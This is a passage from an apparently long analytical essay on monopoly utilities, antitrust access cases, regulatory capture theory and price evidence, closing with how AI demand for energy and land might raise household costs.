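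NTE also needed a connection to Duke's lines. It presented evidence that Duke had told it to wait for invoices, failed to send them, and then accused it of not paying. One Duke official wrote, "breach! breach! punt em!" In September 2019 Duke ended the connection agreement and listed the Reidsville project as "canceled" in a public queue that lenders and customers relied on. NTE complained to FERC, the federal energy regulator, which ruled in May 2020 against the way Duke had ended the agreement. By then Fayetteville had signed with Duke.

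The trial judge examined Duke's acts separately, found each lawful and dismissed the antitrust claim. The Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that a jury could see the acts as parts of one campaign to exclude a more efficient rival. It also rejected Duke's argument that FERC's oversight blocked the claim, because Congress had not given FERC the job of breaking up existing monopolies, a job it did assign in the telephone law behind *Trinko*, and because FERC's ruling came too late to save NTE's chance at Fayetteville. The court noted that the company in *Otter Tail* lost even though the federal regulator had ordered it to connect one of the towns.

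This reading of *Trinko* is sensible, because a right to connect is of little use to a generator whose lenders have already withdrawn. An AI-run supplier that could act in minutes would make the problem worse, unless the regulator could suspend its decisions while investigating.

Duke did not get the ruling overturned. The Fourth Circuit declined, over a dissent, to rehear the case with all its judges. The U.S. Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, advised the justices not to take the case. Duke complained that he had called it "highly fact-bound and case-specific", according to Carolina Journal's *Supreme Court will not hear Duke Energy’s appeal in anti-monopoly case*. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Review Duke Energy Antitrust Suit* (2026) reported that the justices refused Duke's appeal on 12 January 2026. The companies settled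 on undisclosed terms on 6 March, three days before the trial date, according to Bloomberg Law's *Duke Energy Settles Carolinas Power-Monopolization Lawsuit* (2026). No jury decided whether Duke had done what NTE alleged, but the appeals court's ruling stands and binds federal trial courts in its five states.

### What counts as essential

In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, Judge Friedland (2026) ruled for Apple on behalf of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, making it harder for rivals there to obtain forced access. AliveCor had made software that used heart-rate data from the Apple Watch to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. In 2018 Apple changed how the watch calculated heart rate during exercise and stopped sharing data from the old method. AliveCor's software no longer worked properly, and the company withdrew it.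 Apple introduced its own irregular-heartbeat feature at about the same time.

Friedland accepted that the essential-facilities doctrine exists in her circuit and applied essentially the same test as in *MCI*. AliveCor's claim failed at the start because Apple's own feature used readings that Apple shared with everyone, not the data AliveCor wanted. AliveCor replied that a product built on those readings would be worse and that no competitor had managed to build one. Friedland wrote that this was not enough because the doctrine does not entitle a rival to whatever would let it make a better product than the monopolist's.

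Under this reasoning, the owner of the grain port could land all its own wheat at a slow old berth, offer rivals the same berth, and close the fast one to everybody, even if a rival could have used the fast berth to sell bread more cheaply. The ruling protects a rival's chance to compete using the same service as the owner, but shoppers might have gained more if the owner had allowed the better service.

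### Why the claim belongs to the rival

A household cannot use the essential-facilities doctrine to demand cheaper power, because a court applying it can only order access for a competitor. The household benefits later, if the competitor enters the market and charges less.

The law firm in *Trinko* was a customer too, and Justice Stevens, joined by two others, would have dismissed its suit for that reason alone. He thought AT&T was the better plaintiff because the firm's injury was only a consequence of AT&T's. Calculating how much of the firm's poor service was Verizon's fault would have been very difficult, and Verizon might have had to pay twice for the same harm. The majority left open whether the firm could sue. Stevens's argument is persuasive when the rival, like AT&T, has the money and motive to sue, but less so when the monopolist has already driven the rival out of business or paid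 it to settle.

A customer who buys directly from the monopolist has a more direct injury, but the filed-rate doctrine prevents her from recovering antitrust damages by arguing that a rate approved by a regulator was too high. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Keogh v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1922). Suppose a utility drives out a rival and a federal regulator approves a rate of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, when competition would have brought it down to 11. A customer who buys 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year loses $300 and cannot sue to get it back.

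The filed-rate doctrine is meant to ensure that everyone pays the published rate. A customer who won damages would in effect pay less than her neighbours, as favoured shippers once did through secret rebates. To set the damages, the court would also have to decide what rate the regulator should have approved. Customers can still ask the regulator for a lower rate in future, and the government can still sue to stop the monopolist's conduct.

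According to the Fourth Circuit, most federal appeals courts do not apply the filed-rate doctrine to suits by competitors, since regulators set rates to protect customers, not competitors. The result is rather perverse, because NTE could sue over a rate that FERC had approved, while the customers the approval was meant to protect could not claim damages for it.

### Access and excessive prices in Europe

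Under European law too, a dominant company may normally refuse to help its competitors. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use the country's only nationwide home-delivery service, which belonged to a much larger publisher. The EU's Court of Justice said that a refusal would be illegal only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the rival, had no objective justification, and concerned a service the rival could not do without. The small publisher could still sell through shops and kiosks or by post. Its circulation was too small to pay for a second delivery service, but that was not enough to show that such a service was impossible.

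The Court returned to these conditions in December 2025 in *Lukoil I*, which the Dutch law firm Houthoff explains in *Court of Justice clarifies applicability of essential facilities doctrine* (2026). Bulgaria's competition authority had accused Lukoil of keeping rivals out of its oil pipelines and storage. The state had built this infrastructure. Lukoil later bought some of it in a privatisation and obtained a concession to run the rest. The judges held that the strict *Bronner* conditions still protect an owner like this if it acquired the infrastructure under competitive conditions and is free to decide who uses it.

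If legislation, regulation or a contract already requires the owner to give access, the *Bronner* conditions do not apply, and a rival can bring a claim without proving that the facility is indispensable. In *Trinko*, by contrast, the existence of a sharing law counted against the rival. A European government that sold a grid to an AI developer could therefore strengthen later antitrust claims by writing a duty to give access into the licence. In the United States, the same duty might weaken those claims, though rivals could still turn to the regulator.

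European courts also treat a price squeeze as an abuse in its own right. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a rival could bring such a claim even if the dominant company had no duty to supply it. The grid owner who charged 8 cents for delivery and 12 for delivered power would therefore face a much greater risk of liability under EU law than under US law.

The largest difference for households is that EU law forbids a dominant company to impose unfair prices, whether or not a rival is involved. The leading case, *United Brands* (1978), was about Chiquita bananas. The Court of Justice asked whether the difference between the company's costs and its price was excessive and, if so, whether the price was unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. The European Commission lost on this point because it had compared banana prices in different countries without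 properly examining the company's costs.

Later claimants have had trouble with the test too. In December 2024, a British tribunal applying the same principles rejected a claim on behalf of millions of BT's landline customers, many of them older people who had never switched. It found that BT's prices were well above the competitive level but not unfair. Excessive-pricing claims give captive customers a right that American antitrust law denies them, but the court has to work out the seller's costs, as a rate commission would, and then judge whether the price is unfair. These claims are more useful against an extreme markup, such as a 16-cent service sold for 105 cents, than against an ordinary one.

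### Access laws for wheat and milk

Legislators can avoid most of these difficulties by writing access rules for one industry in advance. In 2014 Australia adopted a mandatory code for ports that load bulk wheat, because some terminal owners also exported wheat. The code required owners to negotiate in good faith with other exporters and forbade them to favour their own trading businesses. Owners also had to publish the queue of ships, and exporters could take disputes to arbitration. The competition regulator could exempt a terminal from the stricter duties where exporters had other choices.

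The Australian code was meant to help exporters and the farmers who sell to them. It did little for Australian shoppers, who may pay slightly more for bread when wheat is easier to sell abroad. In a country that imports its grain, the same rules at unloading docks would help shoppers, because more importers could compete to supply the mills.

New Zealand's rules affect households more directly. In 2001 the government allowed a merger that created Fonterra, a farmers' co-operative collecting about 96 percent of the country's milk. In return, Fonterra had to sell raw milk to independent processors. Under 2012 regulations, an ordinary processor could buy up to 50 million litres a season at a price tied to what Fonterra paid its farmers. A processor lost this right once it had collected at least 30 million litres a season from its own farmers for three years. Goodman Fielder, Fonterra's main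 rival in supermarket milk, could buy up to 250 million litres.

These rules address Areeda's complaint about supervision because officials set the price and quantity before a dispute starts, so a new processor does not have to spend years in court. The three-year limit also pushes processors to find their own farmers instead of depending on Fonterra. But the regulations cover only the price of milk sold to processors, not the shop price, and they cannot protect families when world demand raises milk prices.

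### When every rival is AI-run

If AI systems came to run all the generators as well as the wires, forced access could still lower prices. An AI-run rival that could profit at 15 cents would have the same reason as a human-run rival to undercut a price of 20 cents. This depends on the rivals making their decisions independently. If their pricing systems learned to keep prices high without any agreement, which is called tacit collusion, households could still pay the old price despite having several suppliers.

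A rival that gains access may also not use the network to serve people. A developer might demand a place on the grid to send power to its own data centres, and the owner could not refuse for that reason under the four-part test. If the line was nearly full, equal treatment could leave less room for power to homes. An access law could reserve capacity for suppliers that accept a duty to serve households, much as New Zealand reserved milk for small processors.

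People who distrusted AI-run suppliers altogether would benefit more from the kind of access the towns wanted in *Otter Tail*. A town or customer-owned co-operative could buy power wherever it liked, have the owner of the transmission lines carry it, and distribute it under managers the residents chose. To keep that option, the town would need a franchise that expires, a right to take over the local wires at a fair price, and enough people who still knew how to run them.

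## The case that regulation serves the regulated, and the evidence on prices

Rate cases, price caps and access orders all depend on officials who want to protect customers. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists and lawyers, most of them connected with the University of Chicago, argued that officials usually have stronger reasons to protect the companies.

### Favours an industry can buy

George Stigler, who later won a Nobel prize, gave the argument its best-known form in 1971, when he wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate the article with that idea.

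Stigler thought an industry might want four things from the state: cash, barriers against new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and enforced prices. Cash is often the least useful, because newcomers arrive to share it. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. The industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. Barriers to entry avoid this problem by keeping newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938.

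Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Suppose a law takes $5 a year from each of a million households and gives a company $5 million. Finding out about the law and fighting it would cost a household more than $5, while the company can sensibly spend millions to get it passed. Political parties need votes and money, and the company can supply some of both. A legislator who turns down ten industries will face ten well-funded campaigns to replace him, and most of the households he saved money for won't have noticed.

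For evidence, Stigler looked at state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Nationwide, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was long enough that trucks posed little threat. He admitted that his second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and vets, gave weak results.

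Trucking and airlines could have been competitive, so a regulator who kept out newcomers created a monopoly that would not otherwise have existed, whereas a waterworks is a monopoly before anyone regulates it. According to a Chicago Booth retrospective, an economist named Jordan made the same distinction. He found that regulation typically raised prices where firms would otherwise have competed, and his main examples came from transport. For captive customers, the sceptics have to show that a regulator leaves the price close to what the monopolist would have charged. ProMarket's anniversary essay on Stigler's article lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, and its prime example is his sentence about industries acquiring regulation.

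### Votes against money

Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). The regulator in his model wants political support, which rises with the company's profit and falls as the price rises. She therefore raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support from customers as it would gain through higher profit.

Suppose an electricity company spends 10 cents on each unit and sells (30 − P) × 100 million units at a price of P cents. Its profit in millions of dollars is then (P − 10) × (30 − P). Suppose also that the regulator gains one point of support for each million dollars of profit and loses 10 points for each cent the price is above cost.

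| Price (cents) | Profit ($ million) | Support lost from customers | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| 13 | 51 | 30 | 21 |
| 15 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 17 | 91 | 70 | 21 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The company would choose a price of 20 cents, customers would choose 10, and the regulator chooses 15. Cutting the price from 20 to 19 would cost the company only $1 million, so she makes that cut. Near 10 cents, a small increase is worth a lot to the company, so she allows it. If customers hardly noticed the price and she lost only 4 points for each cent of increase, she would set it at 18. If they were organised and angry and she lost 14, she would set it at 13.

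This theory is better than Stigler's sentence and less gloomy for captive customers. It implies that a selfish regulator will usually hold a monopolist's price below the monopoly level, though seldom down to cost, and that regulation makes the most difference in industries that would otherwise be very competitive or very monopolistic. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later reading of Stigler as less absolutist too, although he still insists on the broader point.

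### A tax inside the bill

Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, noticed that regulated companies often provide services they would rather drop. Railways ran empty passenger trains, and utilities built lines to remote farms. A company that had simply captured its regulator would have dropped these services. Posner proposed in *Taxation by Regulation* (1971) that regulators were in effect taxing customers, setting some customers' rates too high to subsidise others.

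Suppose it costs $100 a year to maintain the wires to each of 9,000 town households and $400 for each of 1,000 rural ones. If everyone pays the same, the charge is $130. Each town household then pays a hidden tax of $30, and each rural household receives a subsidy of $270. A rival could profitably offer the town $110, leaving the first company with the expensive customers, so the regulator has to keep the rival out. The barrier to entry that Stigler saw as a favour to the company therefore also protects the rural subsidy.

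Posner objects that nobody voted for this tax and few people know they pay it. It may also fall on poor tenants in town and help wealthy people with country houses. Defenders of the duty to serve can answer that the legislature might never have approved an open tax, in which case the farms would have had no electricity. That is a fair point about results, but a subsidy that survives only because people don't know about it is a weak protection, since a company with good analysts can redirect it towards whichever customers have the most influence.

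### Bidding for the monopoly

In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), Harold Demsetz questioned whether regulation was needed. He argued that the cost of pipes may mean only one company can serve a town, but several can compete for the right to be that company. The town should award the franchise to whoever promises customers the lowest price. If five companies could each supply water for 10 cents, anyone who bid 14 would lose to someone who bid 12, and the winning price would end up near 10. This works only if the town doesn't sell the franchise for the largest payment to itself, because the winner would then charge the full monopoly price and hand much of the profit to the town.

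The idea was more than a century old. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, quote the English reformer Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 imagined contractors bidding to bring fresh spring water to every London house for little more than two pence a week.

Oliver Williamson made the main reply in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976). He wrote that the orthodox attitude among economists towards regulation was one of "disdain and contempt", and argued that regulation did not deserve it. An auction works well for a simple product with a known cost. But a water or power company has to make large investments that are worth little anywhere else, so it needs a contract lasting decades. Nobody can foresee how costs and technology will change over that time, so the contract needs clauses for adjusting prices, auditing costs and settling disputes. A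 town that employs people to administer those clauses has something very like a regulatory commission.

He tested this on Oakland, California, which in 1970 invited bids for a 15-year cable television franchise and promised it to whoever offered the lowest price for basic service. The winner offered $1.70 a month, about half the next lowest bid. But the city had left the price of the better package to later negotiation, so a company could bid low on basic service and hope to make its money elsewhere. Disputes over price, quality and construction delays followed. The contract provided for damages and even termination, but the city was unable or unwilling to take over the cables and find another operator, so it had to either accept what the company wanted or start regulating.

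Williamson recognised that one city is weak evidence, and later studies of cable gave Demsetz more support. Crocker and Masten report that Robin Prager studied 92 Massachusetts communities and found that most franchises attracted adequate competition and that winners did not systematically break their promises. Mark Zupan found lower rates where more companies had bid. However, when Prager surveyed 221 communities across the country, she found that over a fifth had experienced serious problems such as major disputes, delays or poor quality. Only 7 of 3,516 communities did not renew with their existing company. This might mean that people were satisfied, or that nobody could challenge a company whose cables were already in the ground.

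None of these studies shows how the same towns would have done under a commission. Cable television is also an easy case, because a household can cancel it. A water company that breaks its promises has much more power over its customers.

The older history supports Williamson. George Priest, whose research Crocker and Masten also describe, found that American cities once bought gas, water and electricity under franchise contracts much like the ones Demsetz proposed, typically for 20 to 30 years. When detailed contracts failed, cities wrote looser ones and let council committees or arbitrators settle the price during the contract. By the time state commissions took over, these arrangements already worked much like regulation. Bidding has worked better where the buyer is large and expert. According to *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract*, London Underground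 invited bids for a thirty-year contract to run its electricity network and met none of Oakland's problems. But London Underground was buying for itself, not on behalf of thousands of people who can't read the contract, as a town council does.

One advantage of a franchise over permanent regulation is that it ends. If an AI-run supplier's costs might fall quickly, a price fixed by auction for 15 years would be a bad bargain for the town. A short franchise, with the town owning the pipes and bidders competing only to operate them, would avoid much of this problem.

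### Did the first commissions lower prices?

The dispute so far is about motives. It ought to be possible to settle part of it by checking whether regulated customers pay less.

Stigler and Claire Friedland (1962) tested whether regulation affected electricity prices in *What Can Regulators Regulate?* Some states set up electricity commissions decades before others, so they compared average prices in states with and without one, for several years between 1912 and 1937. After allowing for differences in urban population, income, fuel costs and the use of hydroelectric power, they found no significant effect of regulation on prices. Shareholders in regulated companies did not seem to do noticeably worse either. Stigler and Friedland suggested that an electricity company had little long-run monopoly power, since customers could turn to other sources of energy, and that a commission could not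 tell whether the company was performing well.

The study couldn't show that regulation did nothing, though it became famous as proof of that. With at most 48 states to compare, failing to find a significant effect doesn't rule out a useful saving. Peltzman later pointed out a calculation error that had understated the effect. Priest's history raises a more basic problem. In states without a commission, cities still limited prices through their franchises, so Stigler and Friedland were comparing state regulation with city regulation. The customers in the study were also less captive than today's, because a factory in 1912 could generate its own power and a household could light its rooms with gas.

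Gregg Jarrell's *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978) examines who wanted regulation by comparing the 25 or so states that adopted commissions between 1912 and 1917 with those that waited. In 1912, prices in the early group were about 45 percent lower than in the others, and profits were lower too. If legislators had been protecting customers, the states with the highest prices should have acted first. After the early states adopted commissions, their prices and profits rose relative to the rest.

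Jarrell concluded that companies had sought regulation to escape competition. This is plausible, since Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, publicly asked for state regulation as early as 1898. But the low prices of 1912 may not have been sustainable. Once a company had sunk its money in wires, a city that controlled the franchise could hold the price below full cost, so a later rise may only have brought the price back up to cost. William Hausman and John Neufeld argued in 2002 that companies wanted state commissions largely because the commissions reassured lenders. If they were right, customers paid more at first but got a network that investors were willing to expand. Jarrell's result is good evidence that the industry welcomed regulation, but weaker evidence that customers lost by it.

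Neither study observed a modern unregulated network. New Zealand came close to having one in 1994, when it let electricity distributors set their own charges, subject to publishing their accounts and the threat of future controls. Geoff Bertram and Dan Twaddle (2005), in *Price-Cost Margins and Profit Rates in New Zealand Electricity Distribution Networks Since 1994*, found that the gap between prices and costs widened considerably. The government brought back limits on prices in the early 2000s. This evidence comes from only one country, but it covers the industry that matters most to captive customers, and it supports regulation.

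### Returns that did not fall

Modern critics have better data on a narrower question, whether commissions let shareholders earn too much. In *Regulated Equity Returns*, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2019) collected more than 1,500 American electricity rate cases from 1980 to 2018 and compared the return on equity that each commission allowed with the yield on government bonds, which carry almost no risk. The gap between them grew from about 3 percentage points in 1980 to nearly 8 by 2018, an increase that standard models of financial risk could not explain.

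*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis, 2022) estimated what utilities' allowed return would have been if it had followed several measures of the cost of capital since the 1980s. The actual return was between 0.5 and 5.5 percentage points higher than these estimates, at an estimated cost to customers of $2 billion to $20 billion a year. Allowed returns also rose faster when the cost of capital went up than they fell when it went down. When a commission allowed an extra percentage point of return, utilities increased new investment by about 5 percent, which supports Averch and Johnson's complaint about over-building.

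The estimates range from 0.5 to 5.5 points, depending largely on the benchmark. The low end would be a small error in a calculation nobody can do exactly, while the high end would mean that commissions are greatly overpaying utilities. The slow response to falling costs looks like capture, but regulatory lag could also explain it, since utilities usually choose when to file rate cases.

For the example electricity company with a rate base of $1,000 million, each extra percentage point of return on equity cost customers $6.3 million out of a total of $328.3 million. An excess return of 0.5 to 5.5 points would therefore add about 1 to 11 percent to the lawful bill. A captive household has good reason to resent that, but an unregulated monopolist facing a demand elasticity of 2 would charge twice its marginal cost.

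### When generators set their own prices

Starting in the late 1990s, many American states stopped setting the price of generation and let power plants compete. In *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal compared utilities in those states with similar utilities in states that kept cost-based prices, using data from 1994 to 2016. They found that the cost of producing power fell in the deregulated states, as supporters had promised, but prices rose because markups increased by more than costs fell. Much of the increase came from what generators charged the companies that delivered power to households.

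The plants cut their costs, as earlier studies had found, but their owners kept the savings. Price comparisons depend on the years chosen, though. Under cost-based regulation, the price follows the average cost of all a utility's plants, while in a wholesale market the most expensive plant running sets the price for everyone. That plant often burned gas, so customers in deregulated states did worse when gas was expensive and better when it became cheap. Severin Borenstein and James Bushnell (2015), in *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring*, thought gas prices explained more of the changes in customers' bills than restructuring did. It is harder to attribute MacKay and Mercadal's markup results to gas prices, because they measured prices against costs.

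### California, 2000–01

Sellers quickly exploited California's deregulated wholesale market. Under a 1996 law, the state's big utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants and bought power in daily auctions, which opened in 1998. The state froze most households' rates until the utilities had recovered the cost of their old investments.

The summer of 2000 in California was hot, the rivers that feed hydroelectric dams were low, and natural gas prices were rising. Wholesale spending on electricity rose to $8.98 billion, from $2.04 billion the summer before. In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Frank Wolak (2002) estimated what the price would have been each hour if every plant had offered its power at cost. Higher production costs explained 21 percent of the increase in spending. Another 20 percent was the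 extra profit that cheap plants would have made even in a competitive market, because costlier plants were setting the price. The remaining 59 percent, about $4.1 billion, came from market power.

No seller had anything close to a monopoly, but a seller could raise prices without one. Suppose the state needs 40,000 megawatts in a hot hour and will buy them at any price up to a cap of $750 per megawatt-hour. Plants can supply 42,000, but one company owns 5,000 of that, so its rivals can supply only 37,000. If the company's costs are $40 per megawatt-hour and it offers everything at $50, it makes $50,000 in the hour. If it offers only 3,000 megawatts at $750, the state still has to buy them, and the company makes $2.13 million. It has about 12 percent of the market, which an antitrust court would probably consider too small a share to be a concern. An AI-run generator could check every few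 minutes whether it was in this position.

Traders also found ways to exploit the market's rules. In memos from December 2000, which FERC published in 2002, lawyers for the energy company Enron described several of them:

- In "Fat Boy", Enron overstated how much power its customers would use, then sold the surplus at the last-minute price.
- In "Ricochet", it bought power in California, sent it out of the state on paper and sold it back as an import, which escaped the price cap.
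- In "Death Star", it scheduled power around a loop and collected payments for relieving congested lines, though no power had moved.
- In "Get Shorty", it sold reserve capacity it did not have and hoped to buy it back more cheaply.

These schemes got most of the publicity, but simply withholding power or asking too much for it probably cost customers more.

San Diego's utility had already recovered its old investments, so the freeze no longer covered its customers, and their bills more than doubled before the legislature capped them. Customers elsewhere were still under the freeze and paid later. Rolling blackouts began in January 2001, and the state started buying electricity itself, signing long contracts at high prices that customers went on paying for. Pacific Gas and Electric, which was buying power for far more than it could charge, filed for bankruptcy in April. Prices fell after FERC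 imposed controls across the western states in June, although cheaper gas and lower demand helped.

Getting the money back took much longer. FERC's refund order covered only sales from 2 October 2000 onward, because the law at the time allowed refunds only for sales made at least sixty days after a complaint. That left out the whole summer that Borenstein and his colleagues had studied. A federal appeals court later gave customers another way to claim for those months, and settlements eventually passed $6 billion.

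Generators in California were able to charge so much during the crisis because a federal regulator let them set their own prices when buyers had no choice. California is sometimes used as an argument against regulators, since politicians designed the market and froze the retail price. The politicians did make the crisis worse, because utilities that could not raise prices went broke and customers who did not see high prices had no reason to use less.

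### FirstEnergy's law

The clearest recent example of a company paying for the policy it wanted is from Ohio. FirstEnergy, an Akron electricity company, had a subsidiary whose two nuclear plants were losing money in the competitive wholesale market. In 2019 the legislature passed House Bill 6, which provided about $1 billion to keep them open. A household would have paid up to 85 cents a month, or about $10 a year, the kind of charge Stigler thought nobody would bother to fight.

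Opponents tried to put the law to a public vote. According to AP's *Jury can’t reach verdict in corruption trial of 2 ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026), the $60 million bribery scheme paid for both the law and the campaign against that vote. Larry Householder had used the money to elect allies and become speaker of the Ohio House. FirstEnergy admitted in a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors that it had funded the scheme, and paid $230 million. A jury convicted Householder and the former state Republican chairman, Matt Borges, in 2023. Householder was sentenced to 20 years and Borges to five years, according to AP's *Jury deliberating in corruption trial of ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026).

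Prosecutors also accuse former chief executive Chuck Jones and former senior vice president Michael Dowling of bribing Sam Randazzo, who was about to become chairman of Ohio's utility commission. The company paid him $4.3 million in January 2019. A few weeks earlier, Randazzo texted Dowling a list of sums adding up to $4,333,333, and the next day Jones wrote to Randazzo that it would be "paid in full, no discount". The defence says the payment was a lawful settlement meant for industrial customers Randazzo represented, and that he stole it. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died by suicide in 2024, before any trial.

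After six weeks of evidence and more than eight days of deliberation, the jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in March 2026. A grand jury then charged the two men again, on a combined 22 felony counts (WVXU, *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial*, 2026). They also face a federal racketeering charge, but no court has found that anyone bribed the regulator.

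Customers avoided most of the cost. A judge blocked the nuclear charge before collection began, and the legislature repealed it in 2021. The law's subsidies for two old coal plants were still in force in January 2025, according to WVXU's *Feds indict former FirstEnergy executives already facing charges in Ohio court* (2025), and the legislature ended them later that year.

The case supports Stigler on how companies get favours, since $60 million would have bought about $1 billion. It is less useful as an argument for deregulation, because the nuclear plants were already selling into a competitive market. FirstEnergy turned to the legislature because the plants were failing in that market. Customers were an attractive source of money because they had to pay the charge whoever generated their power. The public usually learns only about the schemes that prosecutors uncover, so one conviction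 is weak evidence of how common such schemes are.

### What human regulators have managed

Regulators have probably kept the price of network service well below what an unregulated owner would charge, while allowing companies more than they needed, roughly as Peltzman's model predicts. The studies of allowed returns suggest overcharging of a few percent, possibly more than ten. New Zealand's distributors and California's generators both raised their margins when officials relaxed regulation, within two years in California's case. Stigler and Friedland's finding is too weak to outweigh this evidence, and Jarrell's concerns an industry in which cities already gave customers some protection.

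The evidence does not justify much confidence in any particular commission. Regulators do worst on matters customers cannot easily see, such as the allowed return or a small surcharge, and best when a price rise makes people angry.

Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners. He wrote that anyone who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward its members for something other than serving the companies. A legislature that restricted payments to commissioners would have to word the rule carefully. In Ohio, FirstEnergy paid Randazzo before he took office, so a ban on payments to sitting commissioners would not have covered it.

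## Whether regulation helps when the cost itself rises

A commission can stop a utility from charging more than its costs, but it can't forbid those costs to rise. If AI systems became very large buyers of energy, land and water, they could raise the cost of supplying households even if no supplier overcharged or had a monopoly.

### People and machines competing for land

The economist Anton Korinek modelled this competition in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", he wrote in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. He treated people and machines alike because both work and use resources to maintain themselves and multiply.

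In the simplest version of the model, total output is

Y = T^α × (aH + bM)^(1 − α)

where T is the fixed supply of land or energy, H and M are the numbers of people and machines, and a and b are the amounts of work that one person and one machine can do. In competitive markets, the owners of T receive the share α of output as rent. The rest pays for work.

Owners keep adding machines until one more would produce only enough to cover its upkeep. At that point, a person can earn only what it would cost to have a machine do her work. If a machine does the work of ten people and its upkeep costs half of what a person needs to live, her wage is a twentieth of what she needs to live.

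She might still be comfortable. Suppose the land could support exactly a million people without machines, and α is one half. With the machines, output is ten times as large, and half of it goes to the landowners. If the million people own the land, each has about five times what she needs. If they own none of it, they starve on their wages, although the machines and the total output are the same.

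Korinek's general result is that if machines keep getting more productive, people's wages and eventually their numbers fall towards zero. This may not happen if people keep all the property, if AI systems have no use for the resources that human goods require, or if AI systems still need something that only human labour can provide. The second exception does not apply to electricity, which AI systems use. Korinek also rejects the argument that firms will always need human customers, noting that machines could produce entirely for other machines.

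Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They describe people struggling to afford necessities in a rich economy, perhaps surrounded by cheap entertainment. They add that markets might stop maintaining supply chains that matter only to people. A duty to serve would not solve that problem, because it binds the water company but not the factory that makes its treatment chemicals.

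Buyers have outbid local people for necessities before. In Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, the economics writer Noah Smith mentions farm businesses that take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. He also cites cash crops thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

### Could necessities stay cheap?

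The main counter-argument is that the energy supply is not really fixed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI will solve problems in energy generation and manufacturing, so that the marginal cost of physical services collapses. Its example is a car ride, whose price was once mostly the driver's wage. The cost of solar power could fall in the same way, since much of it comes from making and installing equipment.

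This is a strong argument about cost, but cheaper energy also makes it profitable to run more machines. The price households pay depends on whether supply grows faster than demand. Even if supply eventually outpaces demand, a new power line can take a decade to build and a data centre only a year or two, so households could face years of high prices first.

The supply of land is harder to expand, and cheap computing could make land more expensive. Suppose people spend $40 of every $100 on computing and the rest on land. If the price of computing halves and they buy the same amount, they have $20 more to bid for land. If they buy four times as much at the new price, they have $40 less. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) uses a model of this kind to show that land rents depend on total spending on automated goods, not on their unit price alone. In its basic version, producing those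 goods uses no land, which makes the model too optimistic for data centres and solar farms.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* accepts that innovation could keep wages rising for many years after AI can do every job, but expects physical limits to slow innovation eventually, leaving land and energy as the constraint. It gives a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, though these are one author's guesses and cover only wages. People who owned land or received public money could still eat, as in Korinek's model.

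### How scarcity reaches the bill

Suppose data centres elsewhere buy so much gas that its price doubles. The example electricity company's fuel bill rises from $100 million to $200 million, which raises its revenue requirement from $328.3 million to $428.3 million and its rate from 13.1 to 17.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month pays $32 more each month, but the shareholders still receive $50 million.

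The commission can check whether the company bought the gas sensibly and whether the seller was a sister company. If it finds nothing wrong, it has to allow the increase. Refusing would cost the company twice its shareholders' annual return. A price cap that held the rate down would do the same damage, as it did to Britain's energy retailers in 2021.

Scarcity can cost households more in a wholesale market, where the most expensive plant sets the price for everyone. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) modelled 371 announced projects in Texas that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, the projects added 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to residential costs, about 1.1 cents from higher wholesale prices and 0.5 cents from regulated transmission charges. A regulator that made the data centres pay for every new transmission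 line would remove at most about a third of that increase. Letting developers build gas plants near the data centres cut the total increase to 0.92 cents, which supports the view that new supply helps, though these figures come from a model rather than actual bills.

### Old power at the old price

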